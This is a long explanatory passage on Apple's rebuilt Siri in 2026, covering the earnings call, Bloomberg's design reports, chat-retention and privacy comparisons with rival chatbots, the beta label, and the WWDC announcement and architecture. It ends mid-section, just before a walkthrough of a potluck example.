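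The April call was the last before WWDC. Apple (2026) scheduled it for 2 p.m. Pacific time on April 30, though much of the coverage appeared the next morning. Cook committed Apple to releasing, by December 31, something it could reasonably call a more personalized Siri. He did not give a month, list any features, or say which devices, languages or countries would get it, or whether it would be a finished product. Shareholders were already suing over the earlier delay, so he had good reason to say as little as possible.

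Cook said the collaboration was "going well" when Samik Chatterjee of J.P. Morgan asked how Apple was balancing Google's models against its own and whether it needed to invest more. Cook also said that Apple was investing more and was happy with both lines of work. He didn't mention a test result or a milestone, so the remark is evidence of little beyond his confidence. Unless he was being untruthful, Apple and Google were not in an open quarrel 39 days before their work was shown publicly.

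Reitzes also asked whether agents would lead Apple to make a phone of an entirely new shape. He had heard talk of an "agentic smartphone" but said he didn't know what the term meant. Cook answered that Apple doesn't discuss its future plans, then said the iPhone was selling well. Reitzes had asked mainly about hardware, which Apple almost never discusses in advance, so Cook's answer was not necessarily a refusal to reveal the rebuilt Siri, which Gurman had said would carry out tasks in apps.

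Cook said much more about agents on the Mac. He said customers had been quicker than Apple predicted to buy the Mac mini and Mac Studio to run "AI and agentic tools", and that supply might take several months to catch up. In his prepared remarks he also described Apple's approach as "not AI as a standalone feature". Federighi had made the same argument against chatbots in 2025, and Cook repeated it less than six weeks before Apple presented a Siri app.

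### The handover to John Ternus

Ten days before the April call, Apple had announced that Cook would step down after 15 years as chief executive (Oreskovic, 2026). John Ternus, the head of hardware engineering, would take over on September 1. In the press release, Apple (2026) credited Cook with the Apple Watch, AirPods, the Vision Pro, the move to Apple's own chips and a rise in the company's value from about $350 billion to $4 trillion. It did not mention Siri or AI.

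Had Apple released the personalized Siri with iOS 26.4 in March, Cook would have delivered on the 2024 promise while still chief executive. Instead, he could present the new Siri in June, at what Fortune noted was his last WWDC in the job, but it would reach customers with iOS 27 in September, under Ternus. If the software was delayed again, Ternus would have until December 31, four months into his tenure, to meet the deadline Cook had repeated to investors.

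Apple's sales grew strongly without the new Siri. In the last quarter of 2025, its revenue rose 16% to a record $143.8 billion, and iPhone revenue rose 23%. In the following quarter, iPhone revenue rose 22%. *Apple’s blowout Q1 results are a reminder of what makes the company* (Oreskovic, 2026) still described Apple as "floundering in AI" in its headline, and the fall in Apple's share price in February suggests that investors were worried about future sales.

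Ternus joined the April call for a few minutes and promised to keep Cook's financial discipline. He called Apple's product plans "incredible" but said he wouldn't discuss the details. He presumably already knew how waiting for Siri could delay other products, since Apple had twice held back a hardware product, its home display, for that reason.

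## The interface Bloomberg described and drew in May 2026

On May 12, 2026, twelve days after Cook's last earnings call before WWDC, Bloomberg published a detailed description of the new Siri, which he had avoided discussing. *Apple Plans Customizable Camera for Pros, Siri Design Changes in iOS 27* (Gurman, 2026) described an "always-on agent" with the abilities of a chatbot. Bloomberg added pictures on May 28.

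Much of the design was already public. Bloomberg had reported on March 24 that Apple was testing a Siri app, a chat-style interface and a combined search screen, in an article that also ran as The Star's *Apple plans AI reboot with Siri app, new look and ‘Ask Siri’* (2026). Apple was then still trying out different places for Siri on the screen, including the Dynamic Island, the pill-shaped area at the top of recent iPhone screens that shows live activity such as a running timer. In April, Gurman presented Siri's placement there as a feature of iOS 27 and saw a hint of it in the glowing "26" of Apple's WWDC graphic, according to MacRumors' *Apple Teases Major iOS 27 Feature* (2026).

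### From a spoken request to a written conversation

Suppose someone reading a web page on an iPhone wants to know when they are free on Thursday. They say "Siri" or hold the side button, as before. In the new design, a pill-shaped animation appears in the Dynamic Island, replacing the glow around the edges of the screen used since iOS 18. In the version Bloomberg described in March, a "Searching" label and a glowing Siri icon then show that the software is working on the request.

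The answer appears on a transparent card at the top of the screen, and the user can go back to the web page after reading it. Swiping down on the card opens a conversation that looks like a thread in Messages, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Getting Major Siri Redesign With Chat Interface and Dedicated App*. The thread can contain small cards for the weather, notes or upcoming appointments, so the user could see Thursday's calendar entries there. They could then ask Siri to write an email that includes the free times, one of the examples in the May 28 report.

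This sequence partly addresses Federighi's 2025 objection to chatbots. Users can ask a quick question without entering a chat, which opens only if they make a second gesture.

The phrase "always-on agent" probably meant that users could reach Siri from anywhere in the system. It is slightly misleading because, apart from suggesting apps and actions, the Siri that Bloomberg described waits for a request rather than working continuously in the background.

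### Search or Ask

According to the May reports, a user could also swipe down from the top center of the screen, in any app, to open a search and question bar labeled "Search or Ask". It was mainly for typing, although iClarified's *iOS 27 to Bring Massive Siri Redesign, Dynamic Island Integration* (2026) mentions a microphone button. Users would have to swipe down from the top left corner to see their notifications.

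Before the user types anything, the screen mostly shows the existing Siri Suggestions, according to the full text of the May 28 report in The Star's *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri overhaul and AI features previewed in new images* (2026). These are eight frequently used apps, plus shortcuts for things like a recent web search or a new voice memo. A weather panel also appears in the morning or evening.

Search or Ask looks much like Spotlight, the iPhone's older search tool, which Apple was working to replace. Spotlight mostly finds things. If the user types a friend's name, it lists the contact card, some messages and perhaps a note. Search or Ask was also supposed to carry out requests, such as starting a text message or adding an appointment, and to answer questions using information from the web, with summaries, bullet points and large images. It would use the postponed personal context feature to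 search more kinds of personal data than Spotlight, and the user could start a conversation from any result. A menu in the bar would offer ChatGPT and possibly other outside chatbots.

Gurman wrote that the new search could show "additional data from within apps". Cassinelli, who writes about automation on Apple devices, thought this would rely on App Intents, the standard descriptions developers write of their apps. If so, how well Search or Ask worked with an app would depend on how well its developer had described it.

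With a single bar, the software has to determine whether someone is searching or asking, instead of leaving that choice to the user. Someone who types "Anna" probably wants a contact card immediately, while someone who types "when does Anna land" wants an answer that a language model needs longer to produce. A wrong guess either way would be irritating, and people were used to Spotlight showing results as they typed. In *New report show Images of Apple’s iOS 27 Siri overhaul*, iGeeksBlog warned that a slow or inconsistent Search or Ask could become "another Siri shortcut people ignore after the keynote".

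### The app, the buttons and the camera

The Siri app would open on the user's past conversations, shown either as a list or as a grid of tall rounded cards, each with a summary. It would have a search field for finding old chats and a "+" button for starting a new one, and users could pin their favorites. Within a conversation, they could type into an "Ask Siri" field, switch to voice, or upload images and documents for Siri to analyze. New chats would begin with suggested prompts based on what the person had used Siri for.

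Bloomberg said the interface looked and worked much like the apps for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Apple had little reason to design something original, since so many people already knew how a chatbot app works.

The March report also described two buttons for reaching Siri from other apps. One, also labeled "Ask Siri", would appear in the menus of Apple's built-in apps and send whatever the user had selected to a new conversation. The user could then ask for more information about a highlighted paragraph, for example, or look for related emails. The other, "Write with Siri", would sit above the keyboard and open Writing Tools, Apple's existing feature for generating and editing text. Apple had advertised Writing Tools heavily, but Bloomberg noted that they could be hard to find. The text of the May 28 report mentions neither button, so the evidence for them was weaker than for the app or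 "Search or Ask".

In the Camera app, Siri would become a mode alongside photo and video. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Camera App to Get 'Siri' Mode With Nutrition Label Scanning* (2026) had summarized this part of the plan in April, including a shutter button with the Apple Intelligence logo. The user would take a picture and send it to an outside AI service or to Google's reverse image search. Apple was also working on features to scan nutrition labels and save contact details from a photo, according to the abstract of an April article by Gurman (2026).

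Most of this already existed as Visual Intelligence, which people opened by holding down the Camera Control button on newer iPhones, so AppleInsider called the new mode "a slight rebranding". That describes the technology fairly, but a feature behind a long press is easy to miss, and Bloomberg's report suggested that the move could get more people to use it. It might also get them used to visual AI before Apple released smart glasses or AirPods with cameras.

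### What the May 28 pictures were

Bloomberg's *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026) labels its pictures "Illustrations created by Bloomberg". Bloomberg said it based them on information it had viewed and on people familiar with Apple's plans, who requested anonymity because the software was not yet public. Gurman called them "renders" in the post on X that BGR's *This Is What Apple's Upgraded iOS 27 Siri Might Actually Look Like* reproduced. Apple declined to comment, and Bloomberg warned that the design Apple presented in June could differ.

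Several outlets still called the pictures leaks. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features Revealed in Biggest Leak Yet* (2026) described them as "essentially re-created screenshots". Tom's Guide's *Leaked iOS 27 screenshot renders give us our first look* and 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 leak reveals new Siri design, Camera app, more* also used the word in their headlines, although the 9to5Mac article quoted Bloomberg's explanation and warning in full.

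The information Bloomberg reported can reasonably be called a leak, since it apparently came from people who were not supposed to share it, but the images cannot, because Bloomberg drew them. iDrop News' *Siri's New Island Home* made this distinction, although its headline included "Massive iOS 27 Leak". It added that nobody outside Bloomberg could tell whether Gurman and his colleagues had seen real screenshots or had only heard enough detail to imagine them.

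The difference matters because a reporter who doesn't know the color of a button can leave it out, but an illustrator has to choose one, and readers can't tell which parts of the picture came from Apple. For example, Bloomberg reported in March that the app would have both a light and a dark version, but the app in the May picture is dark, as MacRumors (2026) pointed out. Apple may have dropped the light version, or Bloomberg may have drawn only the dark one.

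Reporting like Gurman's can show that Apple was working on a design when his sources saw it, but he could not know whether Apple would keep it. There is some reason to believe him about the design, since Apple and Google had confirmed the partnership he reported in November 2025. His March report contradicted what he had written in January about the Siri app. A reader of MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Overhaul* concluded that he had been wrong, but Federighi's later account makes a change of plan more likely.

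Bloomberg drew both a Siri mode for the Camera app and an "Add Widgets" panel for rearranging the app's controls. The first test version of iOS 27 had the Siri mode but not the panel, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Camera App Gets Siri Mode, Updated UI* (2026).

Nearly all the articles about the design relied on Bloomberg, so their number added nothing to the evidence. 9to5Mac noted that even the May 28 report largely repeated Gurman's earlier ones, with illustrations added. MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026) summarized the reporting again on June 1, and the most popular reader comment was a complaint about recycled stories.

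The drawings could not show how well Siri worked. Tom's Guide concluded that the features "finally put the iPhone on equal footing with its rivals", but drawings cannot support that conclusion. Even a demonstration by Apple might not have been enough to support it. Engadget's *Here's what Apple's Siri overhaul for iOS 27 could look like* recalled a report by The Information that Apple's 2024 Siri presentation had been closer to an elaborate concept video.

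### What a saved conversation allows

One MacRumors reader had wanted a Siri app since "week one" because Siri's answers disappeared before he could take them in and left no history. His complaint about the older design is reasonable, since a spoken answer has to be short enough to remember, and one that vanishes from the screen has to be short enough to read at once. An answer that stays on screen can be a list of options, a set of instructions or a comparison with links.

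A saved answer is also easier to check, because users who later doubt it can return to the conversation, open the sources and reread what they asked.

The thread also shows users the earlier messages that the model uses to interpret a follow-up, so they have a better idea of what they can leave out. Users can restore this context by reopening an old chat, which lets them plan a trip over several days without explaining it again each time.

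When Apple announced the app in June, it gave a simpler reason, that people could start a chat on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone. Since the iOS 27.2 update in October, Siri can also use the history outside the original thread, for example to recall a restaurant it once recommended.

The interface gives people a better place to read answers, which doesn't help much when they are driving or cooking, or have no screen in front of them. Another MacRumors reader asked in May whether a HomePod, Apple's smart speaker, could finally answer a question without telling him to check his iPhone.

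### Objections before the announcement

The most common objection in these discussions was that Siri needed to work better, not look different. Readers had already made this objection in August 2025 under MacRumors' *Siri to Get New Design on iPhone and iPad* (2025), where one wrote, "We do not need new paint, we need new walls." By May 2026 Apple was also rebuilding how Siri worked, but readers had no way to test the changes, and the most popular comment on the May 12 report was "I believe it when it ships." People who comment on an Apple news site are not a representative sample, but their skepticism was sensible after two years of postponements.

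Other complaints were about the design. The owner of an iPhone 16e, which has no Dynamic Island, wanted to know where Siri would appear on that phone. Bloomberg's reports of March 24 and May 28 didn't explain this, even though the 16e was one of the phones Apple had sold on the promise of a better Siri. John Velasco of Tom's Guide was otherwise enthusiastic but wished the Siri app had a live camera view. He relied on the one in Google's Gemini Live, which can answer questions about whatever the phone's camera is pointing at, and he hoped Apple would at least add a shortcut to the camera's Siri mode.

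Some readers did not want an assistant with this much access. One commenter on the June 1 summary asked whether people could still turn Siri off once Apple had built it so deeply into the system. Another said that only an idiot would let Siri use personal data to complete tasks.

The saved history raises its own privacy problem. People ask chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and anyone who can unlock the phone might be able to search and read those questions. Tom's Guide later expressed this worry in the headline *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts*. Apple had apparently considered the problem, since the reported design let users set their message history to expire.

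## The report of May 17, 2026 on chat deletion and the beta label

On May 17, 2026, Mark Gurman first reported the setting that makes old chats expire, in his Power On newsletter for Bloomberg. He also reported that Apple's internal versions of iOS 27 labeled the rebuilt Siri a beta, and that the label might last until the autumn release. He was right about both. Some of the coverage wrongly described the optional setting as automatic deletion.

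### A timer for old conversations

In a passage quoted by MacRumors, Gurman wrote that users would be able to keep conversations "for 30 days, one year, or forever". Apple's Messages app has had the same three options since 2014. Gurman expected Apple to present privacy as its main advantage over rival chatbots. He wrote that most of them rely heavily on saved histories to personalize their answers, while Apple would put tighter limits on what Siri could remember and for how long.

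A retention timer erases saved conversations once they reach a set age. This limits what someone who later gets into the record can read. With a one-month limit, a partner who knows the passcode, or a thief who grabs the phone while it is unlocked, would find a month of questions instead of several years' worth, though that month probably includes whatever is currently worrying the owner.

The timer doesn't affect who can read a conversation before it expires, where the request is processed, or whether a company trains a model on it. A company could train on a chat the day the user wrote it and still erase it from the user's history 30 days later. Keeping the chat forever in a form that only the user can decrypt would be more private in most respects.

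### What Apple shipped

According to Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, the setting in the public test version was under Settings > Siri > Keep Conversations and had the three options Gurman had listed. Tom's Guide found that the default in the developer version was Forever. Apple could have changed the default before September, so this is only indirect evidence for the finished release.

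Under the default that Tom's Guide found, Siri keeps nearly all conversations unless the user changes the setting. Engadget noted that some short commands, such as setting a timer or playing a song, do not enter the history. Several outlets had given a different impression in May. Entrepreneur's *Apple’s New Siri Revamp Will Auto-Delete Your Chats* described a Siri that "automatically deletes conversations after 30 days or one year", and The Next Web's *Apple’s Siri app in iOS 27 will auto-delete your chats* credited Apple with "defaulting to structured retention limits rather than permanent storage".

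Users can also delete a conversation manually. Intriago (2026), in *Siri App*, warned that the app doesn't ask for confirmation or have a "recently deleted" folder. Nobody can recover a deleted chat, which protects privacy but is a problem for users who delete the wrong one.

By default, iCloud copies the history to every Apple device signed in to the same account, so a question asked in private on a phone could also turn up on an iPad that the whole family uses. A shared tablet is probably a bigger risk for most people than an attack on Apple's servers, because Apple encrypts the synced conversations end to end. According to Apple's *iCloud data security overview*, only a user's trusted devices can decrypt such data, so neither Apple nor someone who broke into iCloud could read it.

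Apple's privacy pages cover syncing but not whether a chat that expires or is deleted on one device is also removed from the others. Deletions would normally sync too, as they do in Messages, though a Mac that had been switched off for months would keep its copy until it reconnected.

Backups could be another gap. Messages is end-to-end encrypted, but if a user has iCloud Backup turned on with the standard settings, the backup includes a key to the messages, and Apple can decrypt the backup. The pre-release iCloud overview did not yet list Siri app conversations, so it does not show whether they have a similar exception. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 26, 2026, states without qualification that the company cannot read the synced history.

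### Records outside the timer's reach

Suppose someone with the timer set to 30 days asks Siri AI which foods make gout worse. The conversation disappears from the Siri app after 30 days. Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests, may have processed the question, but Apple states that it does not retain requests. However, the answer probably also required information from the web, which Apple gets through a separate service called Search. By default, Apple stores Search queries, including those made through Siri, and uses them to improve Search, Siri and related features. Apple's description does not connect these stored queries to the timer in the Siri app.

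A different switch, Help Apple Improve Search, stops the storage, but Apple still stores Siri searches by people who have separately agreed to help improve the assistant.

Apple does not link Siri data to a user's account, but files data about requests under a random identifier that changes several times an hour. This makes it hard to assemble one person's questions into a profile, though the protection is weaker if a question contains a name or an address. Users presumably also cannot ask Apple to find and delete an old request, because Apple would not know which requests were theirs.

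The data about requests includes the type of request, whether Siri completed it, details of the device and, if the user allows it, an approximate location. Apple may keep this data for up to two years and use it to fine-tune Siri and other models. The Next Web was therefore too generous in describing the coming product as an assistant that "does not train on your data".

Apple collects far more data from people who opt in to its improvement program. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* lists recordings and transcripts of what they say, Siri's replies and the links they open. Apple also collects the conversation history of those who use the Siri app. It may keep this data for up to two years, compared with about a month under the app's shortest setting. Human graders review a small part of the data, and Apple may keep that part longer.

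Siri's actions leave records too. If Siri drafts an email and the user sends it, the email stays in Mail after the conversation expires. When Siri works with another company's app, that company's privacy policy applies to whatever the app receives.

### How other chatbots treat old chats

Most rival chatbots keep conversations until the user deletes them, and have a separate mode for conversations that stay out of the history. Their makers often change these rules. The table shows the main settings for personal accounts at the end of 2025, with two exceptions. The first row describes iOS 27, and the table includes Meta's temporary chats, which arrived in May 2026, about a week before Gurman's newsletter, according to The Next Web.

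| Assistant | Default life of a chat | Ways to shorten or avoid the record | Old chats inform new answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | No limit, in the test version | Timer of 30 days or one year | Yes, since iOS 27.2 |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it | Temporary chats, which OpenAI may hold for 30 days | Yes |
| Gemini | 18 months | Timer of 3 months; temporary chats, which Google holds for up to 72 hours | Yes |
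| Claude | Until the user deletes it | Incognito chats | Yes, for paying users |
| Meta AI | Until the user deletes it | Temporary chats | Yes |

By 2025, Google had made 18 months the default for automatic deletion in Gemini, although EMARKETER's *Siri’s privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage* described automatic deletion in Google Assistant and Gemini as opt-in, with a choice of 3, 18 or 36 months. If Apple kept Forever as its default, users who never changed their settings would have a shorter chat history in Gemini than in Siri AI.

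That did not make Gemini more private overall. Google could read ordinary Gemini chats while they existed, and people might review some of them. Google kept the reviewed chats for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user had deleted the originals. How long Anthropic could keep chats also depended on whether users allowed training. In 2025 it began asking Claude users for permission to train on their chats, and it raised the limit to five years for those who agreed.

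ChatGPT's memory feature further complicates the comparison because it can save facts about a user, such as a food allergy, in a list separate from the chats. In 2025, a user who wanted ChatGPT to forget the allergy had to delete both the saved fact and the conversation it came from.

A company that holds readable copies of chats may also be unable to keep its promise to delete them. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright suits. The order covered temporary chats and applied to new conversations until late September. A court could also order Apple to preserve its copy of a Siri history, but with end-to-end encryption Apple would have nothing readable to hand over. That protection would not cover the Search queries Apple stores.

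### Whether the timer supports the privacy pitch

In June, Apple (2026) called Siri "the world's most private digital assistant". The deletion timer does little to support that claim, because it is optional, rivals have comparable settings, and its shortest period is 30 days. A temporary chat is better for a single sensitive question because it never enters the history. Neither Engadget nor Intriago mentioned such a mode in their guides to the Siri app, so the nearest equivalent would be deleting the conversation afterward.

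The timer has one practical advantage over temporary chats because people have to set it only once. With an incognito mode, they have to remember to turn it on every time, even when they are looking up a symptom late at night.

The Next Web reported a more ambitious defense of Apple's approach: people should not have to opt in to protection. Most people leave most settings alone, and those who understand the risks least are probably the least likely to look for a privacy menu. A limit built into the system protects them anyway. This is a good argument, but it supports encrypting the synced history, which requires users only to turn on Siri AI and use iCloud. It counts against the timer as Apple seems to have shipped it, because people who left the setting alone would have kept everything forever.

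Apple may have made that choice deliberately, because people would be annoyed if a holiday plan vanished after 30 days due to a setting they had never seen. But Apple could have compromised, as Google did with 18 months, by making its existing one-year option the default.

Siri cannot use deleted chats to personalize later answers, a drawback The Next Web pointed out in May. Siri can now recall old conversations, but only those that haven't been deleted. If Siri recommended a restaurant in March and the user asks for its name in June, a 30-day timer will have deleted that conversation.

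The loss is probably smaller than it would be with ChatGPT, though, because Siri AI gets much of its information about a person from their messages, emails and photos, which the timer does not delete. After a chat is deleted, a user might have to tell Siri again that they are vegetarian, but perhaps not if they had also written it in an email to a friend.

This also makes Gurman's claim about tighter limits on memory hard to confirm. MacRumors quoted him as expecting restrictions on what information could persist. Leaving short commands, such as song requests, out of the history is a restriction of a sort, but these are rarely sensitive. Otherwise, the known settings limit only how long conversations are kept, and only for people who choose a limit.

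MacRumors readers disagreed about whether protecting privacy was worth the trouble. One thought Apple was going to "cripple itself" for the sake of privacy that no longer existed. Another replied that privacy is also about control and consent, and that a problem can be worth reducing even if nobody can fully solve it. The reader who wrote the most popular comment asked for a button to auto-delete AI from all their Apple devices.

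### A beta inside a finished release

Gurman reported in May that the Siri chatbot might still be labeled a beta when it reached ordinary customers in the finished version of iOS 27. Companies usually use that label for software that volunteers test before release. Apple distributed iOS 27 itself this way over the summer of 2026, first to developers and then to members of the public who signed up.

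Apple's internal versions of iOS 27 had the beta label and a switch for leaving the Siri beta. Gurman saw a "strong chance" that Apple would keep this approach in the developer versions and "even when iOS 27 ships this fall", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Standalone Siri app to offer auto-deleting chat history, launch with beta label* (2026).

Apple kept the beta label through the release. In *iOS 27 Beta 1*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a user who had opted in to the new Siri reported that the settings now read "Siri (Beta)", although the phone still responded with the old Siri. Apple announced on June 8 that Siri AI would be available to users "as a beta later this year", and iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context, Onscreen Awareness* (2026) reported its release as a beta on September 14. Gurman's forecast was correct but not very risky, since the label was already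 in Apple's own builds three weeks before the announcement.

9to5Mac asked in May whether people would be able to opt out of the new Siri without turning off the rest of Apple Intelligence. Apple's October privacy page describes Siri AI as a separate choice, and Engadget found that iOS 27 prompted users after the update to choose whether they wanted it. People who declined could turn it on later in Settings, though some who tried to join during the test period had to wait between a few minutes and a few days. Siri requests from people who kept the older Siri did not go to Private Cloud Compute.

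Gurman had reported that people would be able to leave the beta. Apple's public test version also asked them whether they wanted to join.

### Siri's first beta and Apple Intelligence

The original Siri also carried a beta label when it launched on the iPhone 4S in October 2011, which was unusual for a feature Apple was advertising heavily on television. Apple dropped the label in September 2013, around the release of iOS 7.

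Although Siri carried a beta label, iPhone 4S buyers sued Apple in 2012 because they thought its advertisements had exaggerated what the assistant could do. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2014. Siri remained unreliable after Apple removed the label. PhoneArena's *Apple is reportedly slipping a quiet warning into your iPhone about Siri* (2026) joked that Siri had behaved like a beta for much of its 15 years "label or no label".

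Apple also released the first Apple Intelligence features to the public as a beta, in iOS 18.1 in October 2024. In December, one of them, which summarized notifications, displayed a false headline under the BBC's name saying that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained. Apple responded publicly in January 2025 that the features were in beta and that it was improving them with user feedback. It suspended the summaries for news apps later that month.

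The episode shows that a beta label is of limited use to Apple. Apple could cite it when something went wrong, but the BBC was not satisfied, and Apple had to withdraw the feature anyway. The label also means little to someone reading a false headline on a lock screen, who has no reason to think about whether the software that wrote it is still in development.

### Why Apple kept the label

The simplest explanation for the beta label is that Siri AI was unfinished and Apple told people so. MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026) read the label this way in May. This is consistent with reports from February that described slow and unreliable test versions, and with Apple launching Siri AI only in English, with other languages to follow. The label is also more meaningful because people who are told the software is unfinished can choose not to turn it on.

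A weakness in this explanation is that Apple did not specify in its June announcement which parts of Siri AI were unfinished, or what would have to improve before it dropped the beta label. Because the label covers everything from a wrong flight time to a missing language, users cannot tell from it what to be careful about.

A second possibility is that Apple wanted to lower expectations. PhoneArena called the label an admission and thought it gave Apple "a graceful out" if the assistant flopped. The Next Web relayed Gurman's view that Tim Cook did not want his last launch as chief executive to be a misstep, and that Apple had received "some slack" for the first Apple Intelligence release in 2024. No leaked document or named Apple employee supports these commentators' inferences, but they are plausible, because after two years of delays another disappointing Siri would have been easier to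 explain as a beta than as a finished product. However, a wish to lower expectations fits poorly with Apple's press release, which called Siri AI "profoundly more capable" in both its headline and its second sentence.

The label might also protect Apple from complaints and lawsuits, but it probably adds little to the protection Apple already has in its contract with users. In the usage terms for Apple Intelligence, which cover Siri AI by name, Apple reserves the right to change, suspend or remove any feature without notice and disclaims liability for doing so. The terms do not contain the word "beta". Apple's lawyers would presumably have included it if they had considered the label an important protection.

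The beta label could help Apple more against claims about its advertising, since a buyer who knew that Siri AI was a beta would find it harder to argue that Apple had promised a polished product. It would not have protected Apple in the lawsuit over the iPhone 16, because those buyers complained that the personalized Siri was missing altogether. Apple had the software by September 2026, which put it in a considerably stronger legal position than two years earlier.

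The three explanations could all be true, though the first needs the fewest assumptions. How long Apple keeps the beta label will be better evidence than anything written in May. The original Siri had the label for about 23 months, and the same period for Siri AI would end in August 2028.

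## What Apple announced on June 8, 2026

Apple presented the rebuilt Siri in the opening keynote of WWDC on June 8, 2026, and named it Siri AI. Developers could install a test version the same day. Craig Federighi had said in 2025 that Apple would not name a release date until they could, but Apple still did not name one. Apple (2026) promised most of its new Apple Intelligence features for "this fall" and Siri AI only "as a beta to users later this year". With that wording, Apple could have released iOS 27 in September without Siri AI and still kept Tim Cook's promise to investors.

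### What Siri AI can do

The new Siri app stores conversations, and iCloud syncs them across a user's devices. Apple expected people to start most conversations outside the app. On an iPhone, they can say "Hey Siri", press the side button, or swipe down from the Dynamic Island and type. On an iPad or Mac, they can type a question into Spotlight. Mac users can also Control-click an image, a file or some text and ask about it. Vision Pro users can look at a floating Siri symbol and start talking.

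In one demonstration from Apple's *Keynote* (2026), a presenter selected three price quotes for a shed on his Mac and asked Siri to compare them, and Siri put them in a table. The presenter then mentioned that his son had written to him about an electrical problem. Siri found the message and used it to recommend one of the sheds, then drafted an email asking the supplier to deliver sooner.

Siri AI also takes over Visual Intelligence, Apple's feature for asking about images. The iPhone's Camera app has a Siri mode in which users can photograph food to get nutritional information. In the United States, they can also photograph a restaurant bill and split it through Apple Cash. iPad users can access the feature when they take a screenshot, and Mac users can open it with a keyboard shortcut.

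Siri can draft text from a user's description. In Mail and Messages, it can imitate how the user normally writes to a particular person, for example by using short bullet points for a manager. It also proofreads automatically as people type, including in most third-party apps.

These features are free, but Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) mentions daily limits on some that rely on large server models, including image generation. Most paid iCloud+ plans raise the limits. Apple did not say what the limits are or whether long conversations with Siri would count toward them.

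### Devices and languages

iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later, but Siri AI needs a much newer phone. Two of its improvements, more expressive voices and more accurate dictation, need a newer one still because they depend on Apple's largest on-device model, which Apple puts at 20 billion parameters.

| Device | Siri AI | Expressive voices and better dictation |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, 16 models and later | Air, 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max |
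| iPad | iPad mini (A17 Pro); models with an M1 chip or later | M4 or later, with at least 12GB of memory |
| Mac | MacBook Neo; models with an M1 chip or later | M3 or later, with at least 12GB of memory |
| Vision Pro | All models | M5 model, expressive voices only |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, SE 3, with a supported iPhone nearby | Not listed |

Apple's main press release about Siri AI gave Series 10 as the oldest supported watch, while two others with the same date gave Series 9.

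Every phone covered by the $250 million settlement can run Siri AI, but none gets the new voices or dictation. The lawsuit was not about those features, so buyers were finally due to receive the ones they had sued over. The press releases still did not include instructions on where to swipe on the iPhone 16e, which has no Dynamic Island, but "Hey Siri" and the side button work on any model.

At first, Siri AI would work only on devices set to English, although Apple Intelligence already supported 15 other languages and variants. Apple said it would add more languages "quickly" but gave no detailed timetable, according to *Apple rolls out new, AI-powered Siri at annual WWDC* (Reuters, published by BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Siri AI would also be unavailable at first on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, and on all devices in China.

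### From a request to an action

A program called the system orchestrator coordinates Siri AI, Apple executives told journalists a few hours after the keynote. Speech recognition first turns a spoken request into text, according to TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026). The orchestrator then builds a prompt, the complete input for a language model, and sends it to a model on the device or a larger one on Private Cloud Compute. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) explains that the choice depends on the complexity of the request and the personal context it requires.

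Siri gets personal context from the Spotlight index, a catalog of the messages, emails, photos and other content on the device. Apple rebuilt it for iOS 27. The index is semantic, so it can match a request by meaning as well as by exact words. In Apple's developer talk *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026), an engineer explained that a request for messages "about movies" can find one that contains only a film's title. Siri needed this ability to find the lunch plan in the 2024 airport demonstration.

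The index works entirely on the device, but the messages it finds may leave it, because a model on a server needs the relevant text to answer a question about them. In those cases, Apple relies on the privacy protections of Private Cloud Compute. Current information from the web comes from Apple's World Knowledge Service, which Federighi said the company had been building for several years.

The orchestrator can also use what is on the screen. Without help from an app's developer, Siri can read only the visible text. Developers can label the items on screen so that Siri can identify, for example, the third song in a list and play it when the user asks for "the third one". They can also let Siri pass an item to another app, such as when a user wants to email someone a message from a chat app.

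To carry out an action, Siri AI looks in the App Toolbox, a collection of the actions that the apps on a device offer. Developers add actions through a framework called App Intents, where they describe their app's content, such as contacts and messages, and what the app can do with it, such as sending a message to a contact. The model uses tool calling to pick an action and fill in the details, and the app's own code carries out the action.

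App Intents dates from 2022 and now replaces SiriKit, the system that had connected other companies' apps to Siri since 2016. Apple has deprecated SiriKit, meaning it still works but developers should stop using it. They now get a warning when they build an app that relies on it, according to *Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference 2026* (codemeetai, 2026). *WWDC 2026* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that developers had two to three years to switch. This figure is doubtful because the article cited a conference session due to start more than four hours after the article's publication time.

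The new system keeps one of SiriKit's restrictions. Siri AI can use an action freely only if the action fits one of Apple's schemas, which are templates for common tasks in areas such as mail, photos and messaging. The schema for sending a message, for example, has places for the recipient and the text. A developer whose app does something Apple has not anticipated may have no suitable schema.

Developers discussed this problem in a thread on Apple's forum titled *Does Siri AI work with app Intents that don't fit any Schemas?* An Apple engineer replied that Siri could now recognize phrases similar to those a developer had written in advance. Another developer called this "presently false" and said that people still had to say the exact phrase. It is unclear from the thread who was right about phrasing. But the engineer in Apple's App Schemas talk said that actions need schemas before Siri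 can carry them out, so the developer seems to have been right about the larger restriction.

Siri AI is still far more flexible than the old Siri within those limits, since it can interpret unusual wording, search by meaning and combine actions from several apps. A MacRumors reader who tried the first test version called it a "night and day difference" from the old Siri but noticed that it had trouble getting information from other companies' apps. That is one person's impression, but such trouble would be expected before developers had time to update their apps.

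### The potluck example

In its main press release, Apple gave the example of a user who gets a text about a potluck with friends, brainstorms with Siri about what to bring, and then adds a recipe to the Notes app. Apple did not publish a record of what the software does at each stage. Its general descriptions suggest roughly this sequence:

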